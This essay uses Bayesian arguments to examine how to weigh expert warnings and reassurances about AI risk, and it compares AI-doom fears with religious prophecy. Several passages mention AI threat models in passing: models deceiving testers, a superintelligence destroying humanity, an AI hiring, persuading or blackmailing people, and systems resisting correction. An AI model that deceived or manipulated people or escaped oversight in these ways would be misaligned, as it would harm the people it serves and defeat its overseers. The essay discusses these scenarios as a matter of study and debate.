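A chain of reasoning can also fail when every step is sound. Suppose Ariadne learns that Fred gave Vera an A+. She infers that Vera is a good student, and from this that a certain graduate programme will admit her. Then Ariadne discovers that Fred helps decide admissions and tends to block his best students. The grade is still evidence that Vera is good, and good students still tend to get in, but the grade is no longer a reason to expect that Vera will. Similarly, a company's report that its model deceived testers is evidence that the model can deceive, and a model that can deceive is more likely to deceive customers. But if the companies that publish such reports are also the ones that fix the fault before release, the report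 may be no evidence that customers are in danger.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, is easiest to use with odds. The odds after hearing the evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For the woman with the well, a ratio of nine turned odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of 9 in 13.

The following model is invented, and its numbers measure nothing about real experts. An expert has a motive to warn about AI, perhaps because warnings bring in donations. With probability b he speaks from the motive and warns whatever the facts are. Otherwise he gives his honest judgement, which is imperfect: he warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of his warning is therefore

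(b + 0.8(1 − b)) / (b + 0.2(1 − b)).

Suppose a hearer starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If b is 0, the ratio is 4 and the warning raises her probability to about 31%. If b is 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 and she ends at about 14%. If b is 1, the warning is completely debunked, so the ratio is 1 and she stays at 10%, as she would with the faulty test kit.

A second expert has a motive to reassure, perhaps because he owns shares in an AI company. With probability b he says the danger isn't real whatever the facts are, and otherwise he judges as the first expert does. If b is 0, his reassurance lowers the hearer's probability of danger from 10% to about 2.7%. If b is 0.5, it falls only to 6.9%, and if b is 1, it stays at 10%. Exposing an optimist's motive therefore raises the estimate of danger for anyone who had been relying on him.

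| b | Ratio of a warning from the first expert | Probability of danger after it | Ratio of a reassurance from the second expert | Probability of danger after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 30.8% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 24.6% | 0.34 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14.3% | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 10.6% | 0.94 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |

Even a fairly small chance of bias greatly weakens a warning as evidence. At b = 0.1 the ratio drops from 4 to 2.9, because honest false alarms are uncommon in this model and a few motivated ones increase the total substantially. But even if the expert is as likely as not to be speaking from his motive, his warning is still some evidence. Bourget and Mendelovici favour this graded view, on which a discovery debunks a ground exactly to the degree that it shows the ground not to be evidence.

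A critic who shows that the expert profits from his warnings has not shown that b is 1. The exposure also should not move a hearer who had already allowed for the motive. If she had assumed all along that b was 0.5, she was at 14% before the newspaper story and should stay there. If her 10% itself came from earlier warnings by the same man, the story undermines part of that too, and she has to start from the probability she held before those warnings.

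In the model, applying the discount to only one side changes the result. Suppose the hearer listens to both experts, the fundraiser who warns and the shareholder who reassures, and b is 0.5 for each. If she discounts both, the two ratios cancel out and she stays at 10%. If she discounts only the shareholder, she ends at about 23%, and if she discounts only the fundraiser, she ends at 4%.

She has to estimate b, and how good an expert's honest judgement would be, from outside the model. A pessimist may think that honest experts would detect a real danger 95% of the time, while a critic may think that nobody can detect it at all, which would make the ratio 1 even for a completely honest expert. Srinivasan's worry about neutral descriptions also applies to choosing these numbers. But to use the formula, each of them has to say which number they disagree about.

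### Speaking against one's interest

The second expert has a motive to reassure, so he can warn only when that motive doesn't determine what he says. The probability that he warns is 0.8(1 − b) if the danger is real and 0.2(1 − b) if it isn't. The factor (1 − b) cancels, leaving a ratio of 4 for any b below 1. The motive therefore makes his warnings rarer but doesn't weaken them as evidence. Each one raises the hearer's probability from 10% to 31%, as an impartial expert's would. Likewise, a reassurance from the fundraiser lowers it from 10% to 2.7%.

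Someone who discounts what an interested person usually says should also take notice when he says something else. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* uses car adverts to explain why. Nobody should expect an advert to raise their opinion of a car on average, and someone who thinks better of the car because the company chose to advertise it must think worse of it when the company doesn't. In the model with b at 0.5, the hearer should expect the fundraiser to warn 63% of the time, which moves her probability to 14.3%, and to reassure 37% of the time, which moves it to 2.7%. The weighted average is the 10% she began with.

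Following a model by Randall Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. By contrast, in the model above, the biased expert's warning counts only as much as a neutral one, because his motive either determines what he says or has no effect. But he might instead speak against his interest only when the evidence is overwhelming. If he would then warn with probability 0.4 when the danger is real and 0.02 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 20, and his warning raises the hearer's probability of danger from 10% to 69%.

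All this assumes she knows which way the motive points. When an AI company warns about its own products, some critics think the warning advertises them and others think it invites regulation. If she considers the two motives equally likely and b is 0.5, the ratio of the warning is about 1.9, which raises her probability to 17%. That is higher than a warning from a known salesman would justify, and much lower than a warning plainly against the company's interest would.

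### Five experts with one motive

Suppose five experts all warn, each with b at 0.5. If their motives are independent of each other, and so are their honest judgements, the five likelihood ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 7.6, which raises the hearer's probability from 10% to 46%.

But perhaps all five depend on the same donor, and the wish to please him determines either all five warnings or none. The ratio is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵), which is only about 1.3, and she ends at 13%. Together, the five warnings raise her probability slightly less than one warning alone would. The shared motive would produce unanimous warnings, so unanimity makes it more likely that the motive is at work. That probability is 79% after one warning and 97% after five.

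If four of the five warn and one reassures, the result changes completely, because the donor can't be controlling what they say. The hearer can then treat all five as honest, which raises the ratio to 64 and her probability to 88%. That figure is far too high if the honest experts have all read the same few papers, but the example shows why a field that tolerates open disagreement is more credible than one whose experts all say the same thing.

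Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, reaches a related result using a case where nobody has a bad motive. One person judges a chick's sex from its head movements and says female. Millions of others judge it from its strut and say male. Both methods are 90% reliable and nobody misapplies them. A bystander should still think the two answers about equally likely, because once she has heard one person who uses the strut, she can predict what the rest will say. Barnett concludes that when we can predict with certainty that people will agree, their shared opinion counts only once. By this standard, a thousand people who repeat one famous researcher's estimate of the danger from AI add no evidence to it.

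People who copy an opinion may still add evidence if they check it first. Barnett takes this point from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who distinguishes such people from those who merely parrot. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between rival authorities, and he has criticised the idea that she should side with the majority. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that this is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's underlying principle about non-independent opinions is true in general. So to count AI risk researchers as a single opinion, a critic needs to show that they would have agreed whatever they had found, not just that they belong to the same circle.

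### When the argument replaces the speaker

So far the hearer has had only the experts' word. Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on the site Read the Sequences, argues that their authority matters much less once she also has their arguments. In its example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. Anyone would trust the geologist more at first. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist is at most slightly more credible.

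Yudkowsky illustrates the logic with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, the probability that the pavement is slippery is 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put that probability at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90%. Knowing that the sprinkler is running screens off the night, meaning that learning it is night should not change the estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

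He pictures expert opinion as a similar chain. A true claim tends to have good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, but a hearer who has examined the arguments no longer needs that evidence. By the same reasoning, she no longer needs to know the expert's motives. If she can follow the whole case for expecting AI systems to escape control, the value of b for the person who wrote it is irrelevant.

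One reader of *Argument Screens Off Authority* on the forum LessWrong objected that rearranging its words would give an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. The objection fails because the truth affects the expert's opinion through the arguments, and his opinion doesn't affect how good they are. But this reply works only if the arguments are his sole connection with the truth. An employee who has seen unpublished tests knows things that her published essay leaves out, so her motives still matter to anyone who relies on her opinion for that information.

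Yudkowsky also admits that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out, and that judging a single step may take thirty years of experience. He adds that the hearer has to understand the argument, since otherwise the expert is only "uttering mystical syllables". A Bayesian account in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) likewise predicts that an argument's strength depends on how its content combines with its source's reliability.

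A novice who can't follow the argument can still investigate the speaker. Goldman describes someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a voice nearby names the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the speaker until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, which undermines his testimony as much as any motive would. A juror can ask whether each of two eyewitnesses to a crime was there and how well each can see. Similarly, a novice can ask whether an AI expert has worked with the systems he describes, which is usually easier to find out than what he secretly wants.

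### Selection among arguments

Even a reader who can check every argument has to consider how the arguments reached her. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

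The probability depends on how he chose what to report, even though the report is true and worded the same in each case. If he picked those three tosses before looking, each head doubles the odds and the probability is 89%. If he mentions three heads whenever there are at least three, it is about 59%. If he always reports every head and no tails, then the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability is about 6%.

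The search for arguments about AI can be lopsided even when nobody hides anything. Frightened donors may pay for fifty studies of AI's dangers, while people who find the danger silly may work on something else, so a newcomer never sees the replies they would have written. Inside a company, the missing work may instead be on how a product could fail.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from the AI debate. In the early 2000s, some writers argued for a fast take-off, meaning that AI would go from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly. The post argues that it would have been unreasonable to be very confident of this then, because nobody had answered many of the possible arguments for a slower take-off. When such arguments were later published, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to the slower view. A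 reader in 2005 could therefore have been right not to be very confident in a fast take-off, even if she found no error in the arguments available to her.

Yudkowsky warns against using this correction for selection as an excuse to ignore any argument one dislikes. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject and their own side's best points, so they have no reason to assume that unseen evidence will support them. The correction is for someone who is new to the question and has heard only one side.

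An argument isn't worthless just because someone was paid to make it, either. *The Bottom Line* describes an arguer paid by the owners of two boxes to say which one contains a diamond. The arguer's written conclusion shows only which owner paid more, so b is 1. But the reasons written above the conclusion may still be informative, because false claims are often hard to support. A prosecutor is paid to argue for guilt, but that hardly matters if she names ten witnesses and produces film of the crime.

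### When a motive counts against the claim

In the model of the two experts, the hearer's probability can't fall below the 10% she started with, because the likelihood ratio of a warning falls from 4 towards 1 as b rises and never goes below 1. But she can end up below 10% if she also considers what the expert left out.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, studied this with a reference letter. They gave 95 students at Cardiff University an application from a boy called James, who wanted to study mathematics, and asked how suitable he was. Some then read that his maths teacher called him punctual and said he did his best to look smart, and they lowered their ratings. The same sentence had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met James once a term, and it raised the ratings slightly when the teacher had already praised his mathematics.

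The explanation is that the teacher knew how good James was at maths, wanted to help him, and would have said he was good at it if he could. The teacher's silence about maths was therefore more probable if James was bad at it than if he was good. The students' estimates mostly fit this explanation. Of the 62 who read only the weak praise, just four gave estimates that did not predict the effect. None of the four showed it, but four people are too few to prove much.

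A motive can change how far an advocate's arguments should move a hearer's belief in a claim about AI, because it is evidence of how hard the advocate has searched for them. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of notes on the website Gwern.net, gives a worked example. Arguments vary in quality, with an average of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An advocate presents his best four, which score between 1.07 and 1.10. If he had only six arguments to choose from, these four support his claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1.29. If he had ten, the ratio is 0.40 and the same four count against it, because the best four of ten should have been better. A hearer who began at 10% would go up to 12.5% in the first case and down to about 4% in the second. The notes label the general idea "unlikely" to be right, and failed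 replications count against it as a psychological theory of why corrections backfire, but the arithmetic is sound.

Suppose a company has a strong motive to show that its new model is safe, full access to the model, and a large budget for testing. If it publishes only a statement that early users found the model helpful, the reader should become more worried than she was before. Similarly, if a well-funded campaign group has spent ten years looking for evidence that AI systems will turn on people and offers only comparisons with films, she should lower her estimate of the danger. In both cases, knowing the motive should lead her to count the statement as evidence against its conclusion, not just disregard it, because better arguments would probably have appeared if they existed.

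*The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes a similar effect in politics, where negative information about a candidate can strengthen a rational voter's good opinion of him.

The inference fails if the speaker had another reason for leaving evidence out. A company may withhold its best evidence because it would reveal trade secrets or teach someone how to misuse the model. A researcher may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Silence is then about as likely whether the claim is true or false, as it was with the tutor who barely knew James. Good evidence may also not exist yet. A forecast about systems that nobody has built will rest on weak arguments even if it is correct. Weak arguments therefore count against it much less than against a claim about a product already on sale.

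The listener also needs to know a good deal about the people she is listening to. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied parties who can withhold facts but whose statements the listener can verify. They found that a shrewd listener who understands the subject and the parties' interests may learn everything relevant even from a single interested party. A listener who lacks that understanding can't generally rely on competition between the parties to make up for it, though competition can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Most of the public is closer to the second listener. According to Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, earlier research also found that people don't sufficiently treat a failure to disclose as bad news.

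## Comparing AI doom with religious prophecy

Even to people who can't follow the technical case for an AI catastrophe, the warning can sound like religious prophecy. A small group announces that a being of enormous power may soon end the world unless others act now. Some critics conclude that the fear of AI is a kind of religion, and that outsiders should treat it like other prophecies of the end of the world. They often call it millenarian, after the belief that a sudden event will soon transform the whole world.

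### From Geraci to Sankar

*Apocalyptic AI*, a paper by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, compares early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in detail with popular science books about robots and AI. In the ancient writings, people who feel out of place in the world expect God to intervene in history, end it, and make a new world where they will live forever in glorified bodies. In the modern books, evolution guarantees the outcome instead of God, and people upload their minds into machines and live in perfect virtual bodies. The futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, whom Thelot also discusses, imagined such a future and looked forward to it, so a critic who cites Geraci against pessimists must also argue that the fear of AI has the same source as the hope.

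Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, compared the fear of AI doom to religious prophecy in a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, which argues that a machine might improve itself far beyond human intelligence and destroy humanity in pursuit of its goals. Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine robed strangers at the front door who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener could take the inside view, questioning them and judging their arguments, or take the outside view and conclude from the robes, the beads and the remote compound that this is a cult, even if an hour's conversation has completely persuaded him.

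He had a personal reason to distrust persuasion. As a young man in Vermont, he listened to a late-night radio show about conspiracies while driving home, and sometimes pulled over convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who read a series of alternative histories by cranks and found each one convincing, then found each rebuttal convincing too. Because the histories contradicted one another, Alexander decided that he couldn't trust his own judgement of such arguments, an attitude he called "epistemic learned helplessness". If someone is as likely to be convinced by a false argument as by a true one, their being convinced is no evidence that the argument is true.

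Under the heading "Religion 2.0", Cegłowski argues that believers in superintelligence imagine building God instead of believing in God from the start, which lets even committed atheists have the comforts of faith. In his account, their AI is all-powerful, all-knowing, and either benevolent or a devil. They insist everyone must act at once, and they need money. He counts four routes to immortality in their ideas: medical nanotechnology, brain scanning, reconstruction from other people's memories, and restoration from a backup if we already live in a simulation.

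Many of Cegłowski's outside arguments are about how the belief affects people. He thinks it makes them grandiose, gives them an excuse to collect everyone's data, and draws their attention away from poverty and disease. The belief could have all these effects even if it were correct. He also makes eleven objections to Bostrom's reasoning, so he doesn't rely on the comparison with religion alone.

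The investor Marc Andreessen compared the AI risk movement to a millenarian cult in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* and said its members offer no testable hypothesis. In September 2026, Sankar said the "doomsday cult" had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing", as quoted by Townhall. In an interview on 11 October, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he said that people who take Coxon for a technically informed researcher will hear a scientific critique and may well panic. Sankar considers it a theological critique, which people can weigh against the facts about AI.

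AI research is much older than the early 2000s, but Sankar is right that some people feared superintelligence before today's systems existed, so their fear can't have come from watching those systems. That hardly discredits it, because a useful warning has to come before the thing it warns about. Cegłowski's own talk opens with an example from 1945, when someone asked, before the first test of an atomic bomb, whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists at Los Alamos took the question seriously, worked out the answer from well-understood laws, and went ahead. Critics can reasonably ask whether people who feared superintelligence early have learned anything since, but the early date of their fear doesn't show that they haven't.

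### Which features match

The table compares a typical Christian apocalypse with the two main stories about superintelligence. Believers differ, so each cell describes a common version.

| Feature | Christian apocalypse | AI catastrophe | AI utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | Christ will return and end the present age | AI may soon surpass people and kill them | AI will soon surpass people and fulfil their hopes |
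| Judgement | God judges the living and the dead | None | None |
| Salvation | Eternal life for the faithful | Survival, if people solve alignment or stop in time | Abundance, and perhaps immortality |
| An elect | The faithful, whom God saves | People who see the danger, who would die with everyone else | People who build AI, though they promise that everyone will benefit |
| Urgency | Repent before the end | Act before anyone builds superintelligence | Build it quickly, because delay costs lives |
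| Human control | God has settled the outcome | People can still prevent it | History is already heading there |

The fear of AI most resembles religion in its prophecy and urgency, but those features are common outside religion. Campaigners against smoking also predicted mass death, demanded quick action and asked for donations. Judgement is much more distinctive of religion, but it is a poor match for the fear of AI. The AI in Bostrom's argument would kill people because they are in its way or made of useful atoms, whether or not they deserved to die. The nearest thing to a last judgement is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the forum LessWrong about a future AI that punishes everyone who failed to help create it, but the argument about self-improvement doesn't depend on it.

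Promises of an AI paradise resemble religious prophecy at least as closely as fears of AI doom do. For example, they include a form of eternal life, though it differs from the religious one. *Death and Apocalypse in the Digital Megamachine* observes that in the older Jewish and Christian view, people reach immortality only through death, as souls united with God, whereas the modern version promises to keep them literally alive.

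Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion writing for The Immanent Frame, finds a prophetic tone in the promises of AI's leading investors and executives. Andreessen compared the pessimists to a cult, and later that year published a manifesto in which he repeats "we believe" like a creed and expects AI to help people become "fully human". Sam Altman of OpenAI has announced an "intelligence age". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that humanity was already heading toward peace and prosperity and that AI will get it there sooner. Amodei has also urged companies to slow down because of the danger, so a critic who attributes his views to religion has to explain both his hope and his fear that way.

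In Outlook India's *AI Researchers Have Started Smoking, Believing AI Will Cure Cancer*, Sankar objects that stories of extinction and stories of utopia both give ordinary people no say in what happens. This is a fair description of some promises of utopia, but it is less fair to pessimists such as Coxon, who warn people because they think people can still prevent the disaster. The researchers in Sankar's smoking anecdote, none of them named, trust AI to cure them, so the anecdote illustrates faith in AI rather than fear of it.

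Van Geuns uses the label "secular religion" to show scholars where people are placing their hopes for a better age, not to refute anyone. She calls it "not a gotcha but a guidepost". She contrasts her approach with that of Émile Torres, a critic who says atheists hold such hopes because they miss the meaning that religion once gave. Torres grew up among evangelical Christians who expected the apocalypse, later joined the New Atheists and then the circles around AI, which Torres now opposes. Someone could easily use that history to explain Torres's opposition too, and we would learn just as little about AI from it.

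### MIRI's reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded to study the safety of advanced AI, replied to Cegłowski in 2017. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* goes through eleven inside arguments and eleven outside ones. One inside argument is that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, so a superintelligence without a body might be equally helpless with us. MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to deal with the cat, and that people are much easier than cats to persuade, pay or blackmail.

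MIRI first answers the outside arguments with the example of flight. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly. A gambler who bet against the Wright brothers because of that history would have lost his money, and he could have avoided the loss only by looking into the engineering. MIRI accepts that looking crankish is some evidence against an idea, but argues that once a listener has heard good arguments from one apparent crank and bad ones from another, how crankish they look adds little further evidence.

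MIRI similarly notes that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, but medicine can actually do it. Because the promises are alike, people have to look at the arguments and results to tell the difference. MIRI agrees that people should worry about ideas that play to their biases, but argues that the existence of a bias can't support a confident prediction about technology.

Cegłowski also complained that belief in superintelligence brings a set of other strange beliefs with it. MIRI answers that the beliefs are separable, since someone can worry about AI and still think nanotechnology impossible. It adds that anyone who understood the Industrial Revolution at its start would have had to make some extreme-sounding predictions. In response to the suspicion that every generation thinks it lives at the decisive moment, MIRI agrees that people should start out doubtful but notes that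 decisive moments have occurred. It cites four from the economist Robin Hanson: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, the invention of agriculture, and industrialism.

MIRI's most general objection is that outside arguments, such as dismissing a claim because of who makes it, are too easy to use against unusual views that are correct. They therefore fail MIRI's test for a useful argument, which is that it should be more likely to work against a false claim than against a true one. In MIRI's example, one clown says that two and two make four, and another says that they make five. A critic can dismiss both for being clowns, but can show that zero equals one follows only from the second clown's claim.

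MIRI illustrates this with Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose high-yielding wheat helped to prevent famines. If he had predicted that he would save a billion lives, someone relying on the outside view would have dismissed him, because hardly anyone in history could truthfully say such a thing. The same reasoning would rule out every other unprecedented achievement. MIRI thinks this policy is tolerable when experiments take little effort and carry little risk, since people will soon see that a good idea works. It considers the policy fatal when experiments could do great harm, above all when they could cause human extinction.

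### A reader who can't judge the arguments

MIRI's reply works well for people who can follow the arguments. Many people can't, and they have to start from somewhere.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a hundred startling predictions about the fate of the world is true, and that 60% of both the true and the false ones come from groups that resemble religious sects. If MIRI is right about the clowns, the real rates are also roughly equal. A reader who notices the resemblance then has no reason to move her probability from 1%. If only 20% of the true predictions come from such groups, and the rate for false ones is still 60%, the resemblance lowers her probability to about 0.3%. MIRI's objection is therefore a reason not to go below 1%, but it isn't a reason to go above it. To raise her probability from 1% to 10%, the arguments about AI would need a combined likelihood ratio of 11.

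The same reasoning applies to Borlaug. A farmer who didn't know him would have been right to doubt a prediction that his work would save a billion lives, because nearly everyone who says such things is wrong. But the farmer could have let him plant one field and checked the harvest, long before the billion lives were saved. Readers can similarly ask AI pessimists for predictions about systems that already exist or soon will. MIRI admits that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem", and recommends stating ideas precisely enough for others to show that they are wrong.

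The comparison with medicine also helps a lay reader less than it seems to, because patients trust medicine largely for its results. The forecast of an AI catastrophe has arguments behind it but can't yet have results of that kind. For centuries doctors had elaborate arguments for bleeding people, and a patient who judged by the arguments alone might well have agreed to it.

MIRI also uses an outside argument, saying that the concern about AI looks pretty good even on surface appearances and listing Stuart Russell, Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known researchers who share it. This is a reasonable reply to someone who has brought up robes and beads, and it may be the most useful part of the document for a reader who can't judge the arguments. But a list of supporters doesn't show how many equally eminent researchers disagree. A reader who accepts eminence as evidence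 for the belief may also treat signs of a closed group as evidence against it.

Alexander's problem is harder to answer, because someone who finds every clever argument convincing gains nothing by listening to more of them. MIRI's advice to go into the details would only expose him to more persuasion. But he should also distrust the reassuring arguments, including Cegłowski's, which are witty and come from a speaker who says he wants to vaccinate his audience. He therefore has a reason to stay near the probability he started with, but not to move to zero.

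### Löwith, Blumenberg and inherited ideas

The charge that modern people have unknowingly kept a religious belief is older than the debate about AI. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas and visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, recounts its history in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is a secularized form of eschatology, the doctrine of the last things. Christians expected history to end in the kingdom of God, and he thought modern people kept this expectation after they stopped believing in God. This was meant to discredit the belief in progress. Modern thinkers claimed to have replaced dogma with reason, so it would be damaging to find that their central idea was dogma.

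Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in 1964 that the idea of progress had a different origin. During the Middle Ages the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, and people gradually came to see history as something they made themselves through discoveries and inventions. The idea of progress came out of that experience. But Christianity had taught people to ask where history as a whole was going, and when its answer lost credibility, they used progress to answer the question. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", meaning that an idea with new content took over a role that Christian belief had left empty.

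When a hospital moves into a former monastery, a visitor may notice that the wards look like monks' cells, but the treatment doesn't come from the monks' rule. The old building can still cause trouble if the rooms are the wrong shape for the work. Blumenberg thought something similar happened to the idea of progress. Small, well-supported claims about improving knowledge grew into grand theories of the purpose of history, because people still wanted an answer as big as the one religion had given them. He blamed religion's old promise for this more than the idea of progress itself.

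If Blumenberg is right, a critic of AI pessimism has to do more than show that superintelligence plays a role God once played. The critic also has to find out whether the pessimists' claims about it came from theology or from computer science, and may well find some of each. The claim that a capable system could resist correction is about how such systems work, but the claim that an aligned superintelligence would settle every human question for good looks more like an attempt to fill God's old role. Moynihan thinks this hope distorts the debate.

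Moynihan draws parallels that are much more specific than urgency and donations. Medieval theologians such as William of Ockham did not want to put limits on God, so they described a being that could manipulate matter and minds in any way. They distinguished how God has chosen to act from the much wider range of ways he could act, which Moynihan compares to the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He also finds predecessors for people who want to speed up AI. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit, believed that technology was building a planetary mind whose completion would require the death of the old humanity.

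These parallels are striking, but two groups who think carefully about an unlimited agent will probably draw similar distinctions even if neither has read the other, just as mathematicians in different countries have independently discovered the same theorem. To show that one group inherited its ideas from the other, a historian would want evidence such as a teacher, a book or a borrowed phrase that links them.

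Moynihan also argues that religious apocalypse and human extinction are different ideas. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by rewarding the good and revealing that history had a meaning, whereas extinction ends morality and leaves a physical universe with no one to value anything in it. In a 2020 book he argued that the idea of extinction is distinctly modern. He has since qualified this, and now thinks that people who discuss the final fate of morality are especially tempted to stretch sensible ideas to meet religious needs, and that he may have done so himself. He still insists that AI could pose extreme and existential risks, and that this is why people should take care not to distort them when describing them.

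A believer in the Last Judgement can look forward to it, but extinction by AI offers nobody a reward. This difference weakens the theory that pessimism about AI is a comfort for people who have lost their faith. A critic could reply that the comfort comes from belonging to the few who might prevent extinction, which is possible but needs its own evidence.

### The record of failed apocalypses

People who compare AI pessimists with prophets often add that the prophets were always wrong. This is a separate argument, because it depends on how past forecasts turned out, not on whether they sounded religious.

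*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 Palladium essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, reviews past fears of technological catastrophe. After the First World War, writers and politicians across the West came to believe that new weapons would destroy civilization. After the Second, many people expected nuclear weapons to destroy it, first through blast, then fallout, and from the 1980s a "nuclear winter" in which soot blocks sunlight. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) described exhausted resources and a poisoned planet. Fears that global warming would make the earth uninhabitable followed, and then fears of AI.

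Landau-Taylor sees a common pattern in how these fears spread. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then use looser arguments to tell the public a vivid story in which it happens within a decade or two. Activists and journalists drop the qualifications. People wait about twenty or thirty years and then lose interest, often without anyone refuting the original reasoning. He thinks the unjustified step is going from "possible in principle" to "soon", and that AI pessimists take it too.

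He also says that people should evaluate each prediction's reasoning apart from the trend, and that the trend doesn't show whether to fear disaster in five years or in five hundred. His essay therefore supports demanding a complete argument, and doesn't justify rejecting a prediction without examining its argument just because earlier predictions failed.

Landau-Taylor's examples are hard to count because they failed in different ways. The prediction of famines in the 1970s clearly failed, since the decade ended without the predicted collapse. Nuclear winter was a forecast of what would follow a large nuclear war, and no such war has happened. Landau-Taylor cites oil fires and wildfires whose smoke behaved differently from the models, which is evidence against the theory, but the passage of time isn't. Warnings about pollution were heeded. Wealthy countries mandated cleaner industry throughout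 the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so the people who gave those warnings shouldn't be counted as false prophets.

Other forecasters were wrong about the end of the world but right about serious dangers. In 1932, the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air attacks. Bombers did destroy many cities in the Second World War, which killed about 7% of Europe's population by Landau-Taylor's estimate, but civilization recovered. Someone who dismissed Baldwin as a prophet of doom would have been right that civilization would survive, but badly unprepared for the war.

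The choice of reference class also matters. Hanson's list of four transitions, which MIRI cites, includes only events that changed the world, because nobody lists the transitions that never came. A list of failed apocalypses is biased the other way if it leaves out the warnings that people heeded.

### What survival can show

The record of failed doomsday predictions is even weaker evidence against a prediction of total extinction, because if such a prediction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

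Suppose ten technologies each had a 20% chance of killing everyone during the past century. Humanity would have had about an 11% chance of surviving all ten. Any survivors looking back would see ten failed predictions of extinction. They would see the same record if each technology had carried only a 0.1% chance. On this reasoning, survivors couldn't tell from the failed predictions whether the risk had been high or low.

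Now suppose the ten predictions were of famines that would kill a tenth of humanity. Most people would survive such a famine and could record it. If each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, the chance of seeing no famines would be 11%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 99%. Ten misses are therefore about nine times as likely if the dangers were tiny as if they were serious, so they are evidence that the forecasters exaggerated.

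Some philosophers think that survival counts for more than this. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and survives. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, our survival may be some evidence that past dangers were small. But it would be evidence only about those dangers, and we can infer little about whether an AI system would resist being switched off from the fact that nuclear weapons haven't killed everyone.

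Sceptics have a stronger case against the lesser predictions that AI pessimists have made. In the CBS News interview, Sankar says that the doomsayers told the public that an early OpenAI language model was too dangerous to release, and that they have "basically been wrong". Everyone could observe what happened after the release. Such mistakes make forecasters less credible, particularly if they reached the smaller forecasts by the same reasoning as their prediction of doom, though smaller forecasts that came true should make them more credible.

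### What a debunking argument would need

To turn the comparison with religion into a debunking argument, a critic has to show how religion influenced the belief. Resemblance may suggest where to look. The influence could come through a person's upbringing, through ideas that Western culture has kept since the Middle Ages, or through a movement that recruits and teaches researchers. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru propose the last of these when they trace AI development to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL. Sankar names effective altruism, and says that the vast majority of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers share its outlook. The German article *Palantir-Aktie bleibt volatil* notes that no independent evidence supports that claim.

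Landau-Taylor's history counts against the view that fear of a technological apocalypse is simply leftover Christianity. He finds no such popular fear during the Industrial Revolution, or in the decades after 1860 when trains and electric light changed daily life in the cities. Christian belief was stronger in Europe then than it is today. The fear became widespread only after a war showed what industrial weapons could do, as one would expect if people were reacting to evidence. He also points out that Christian millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas the modern fear is that technology will destroy society.

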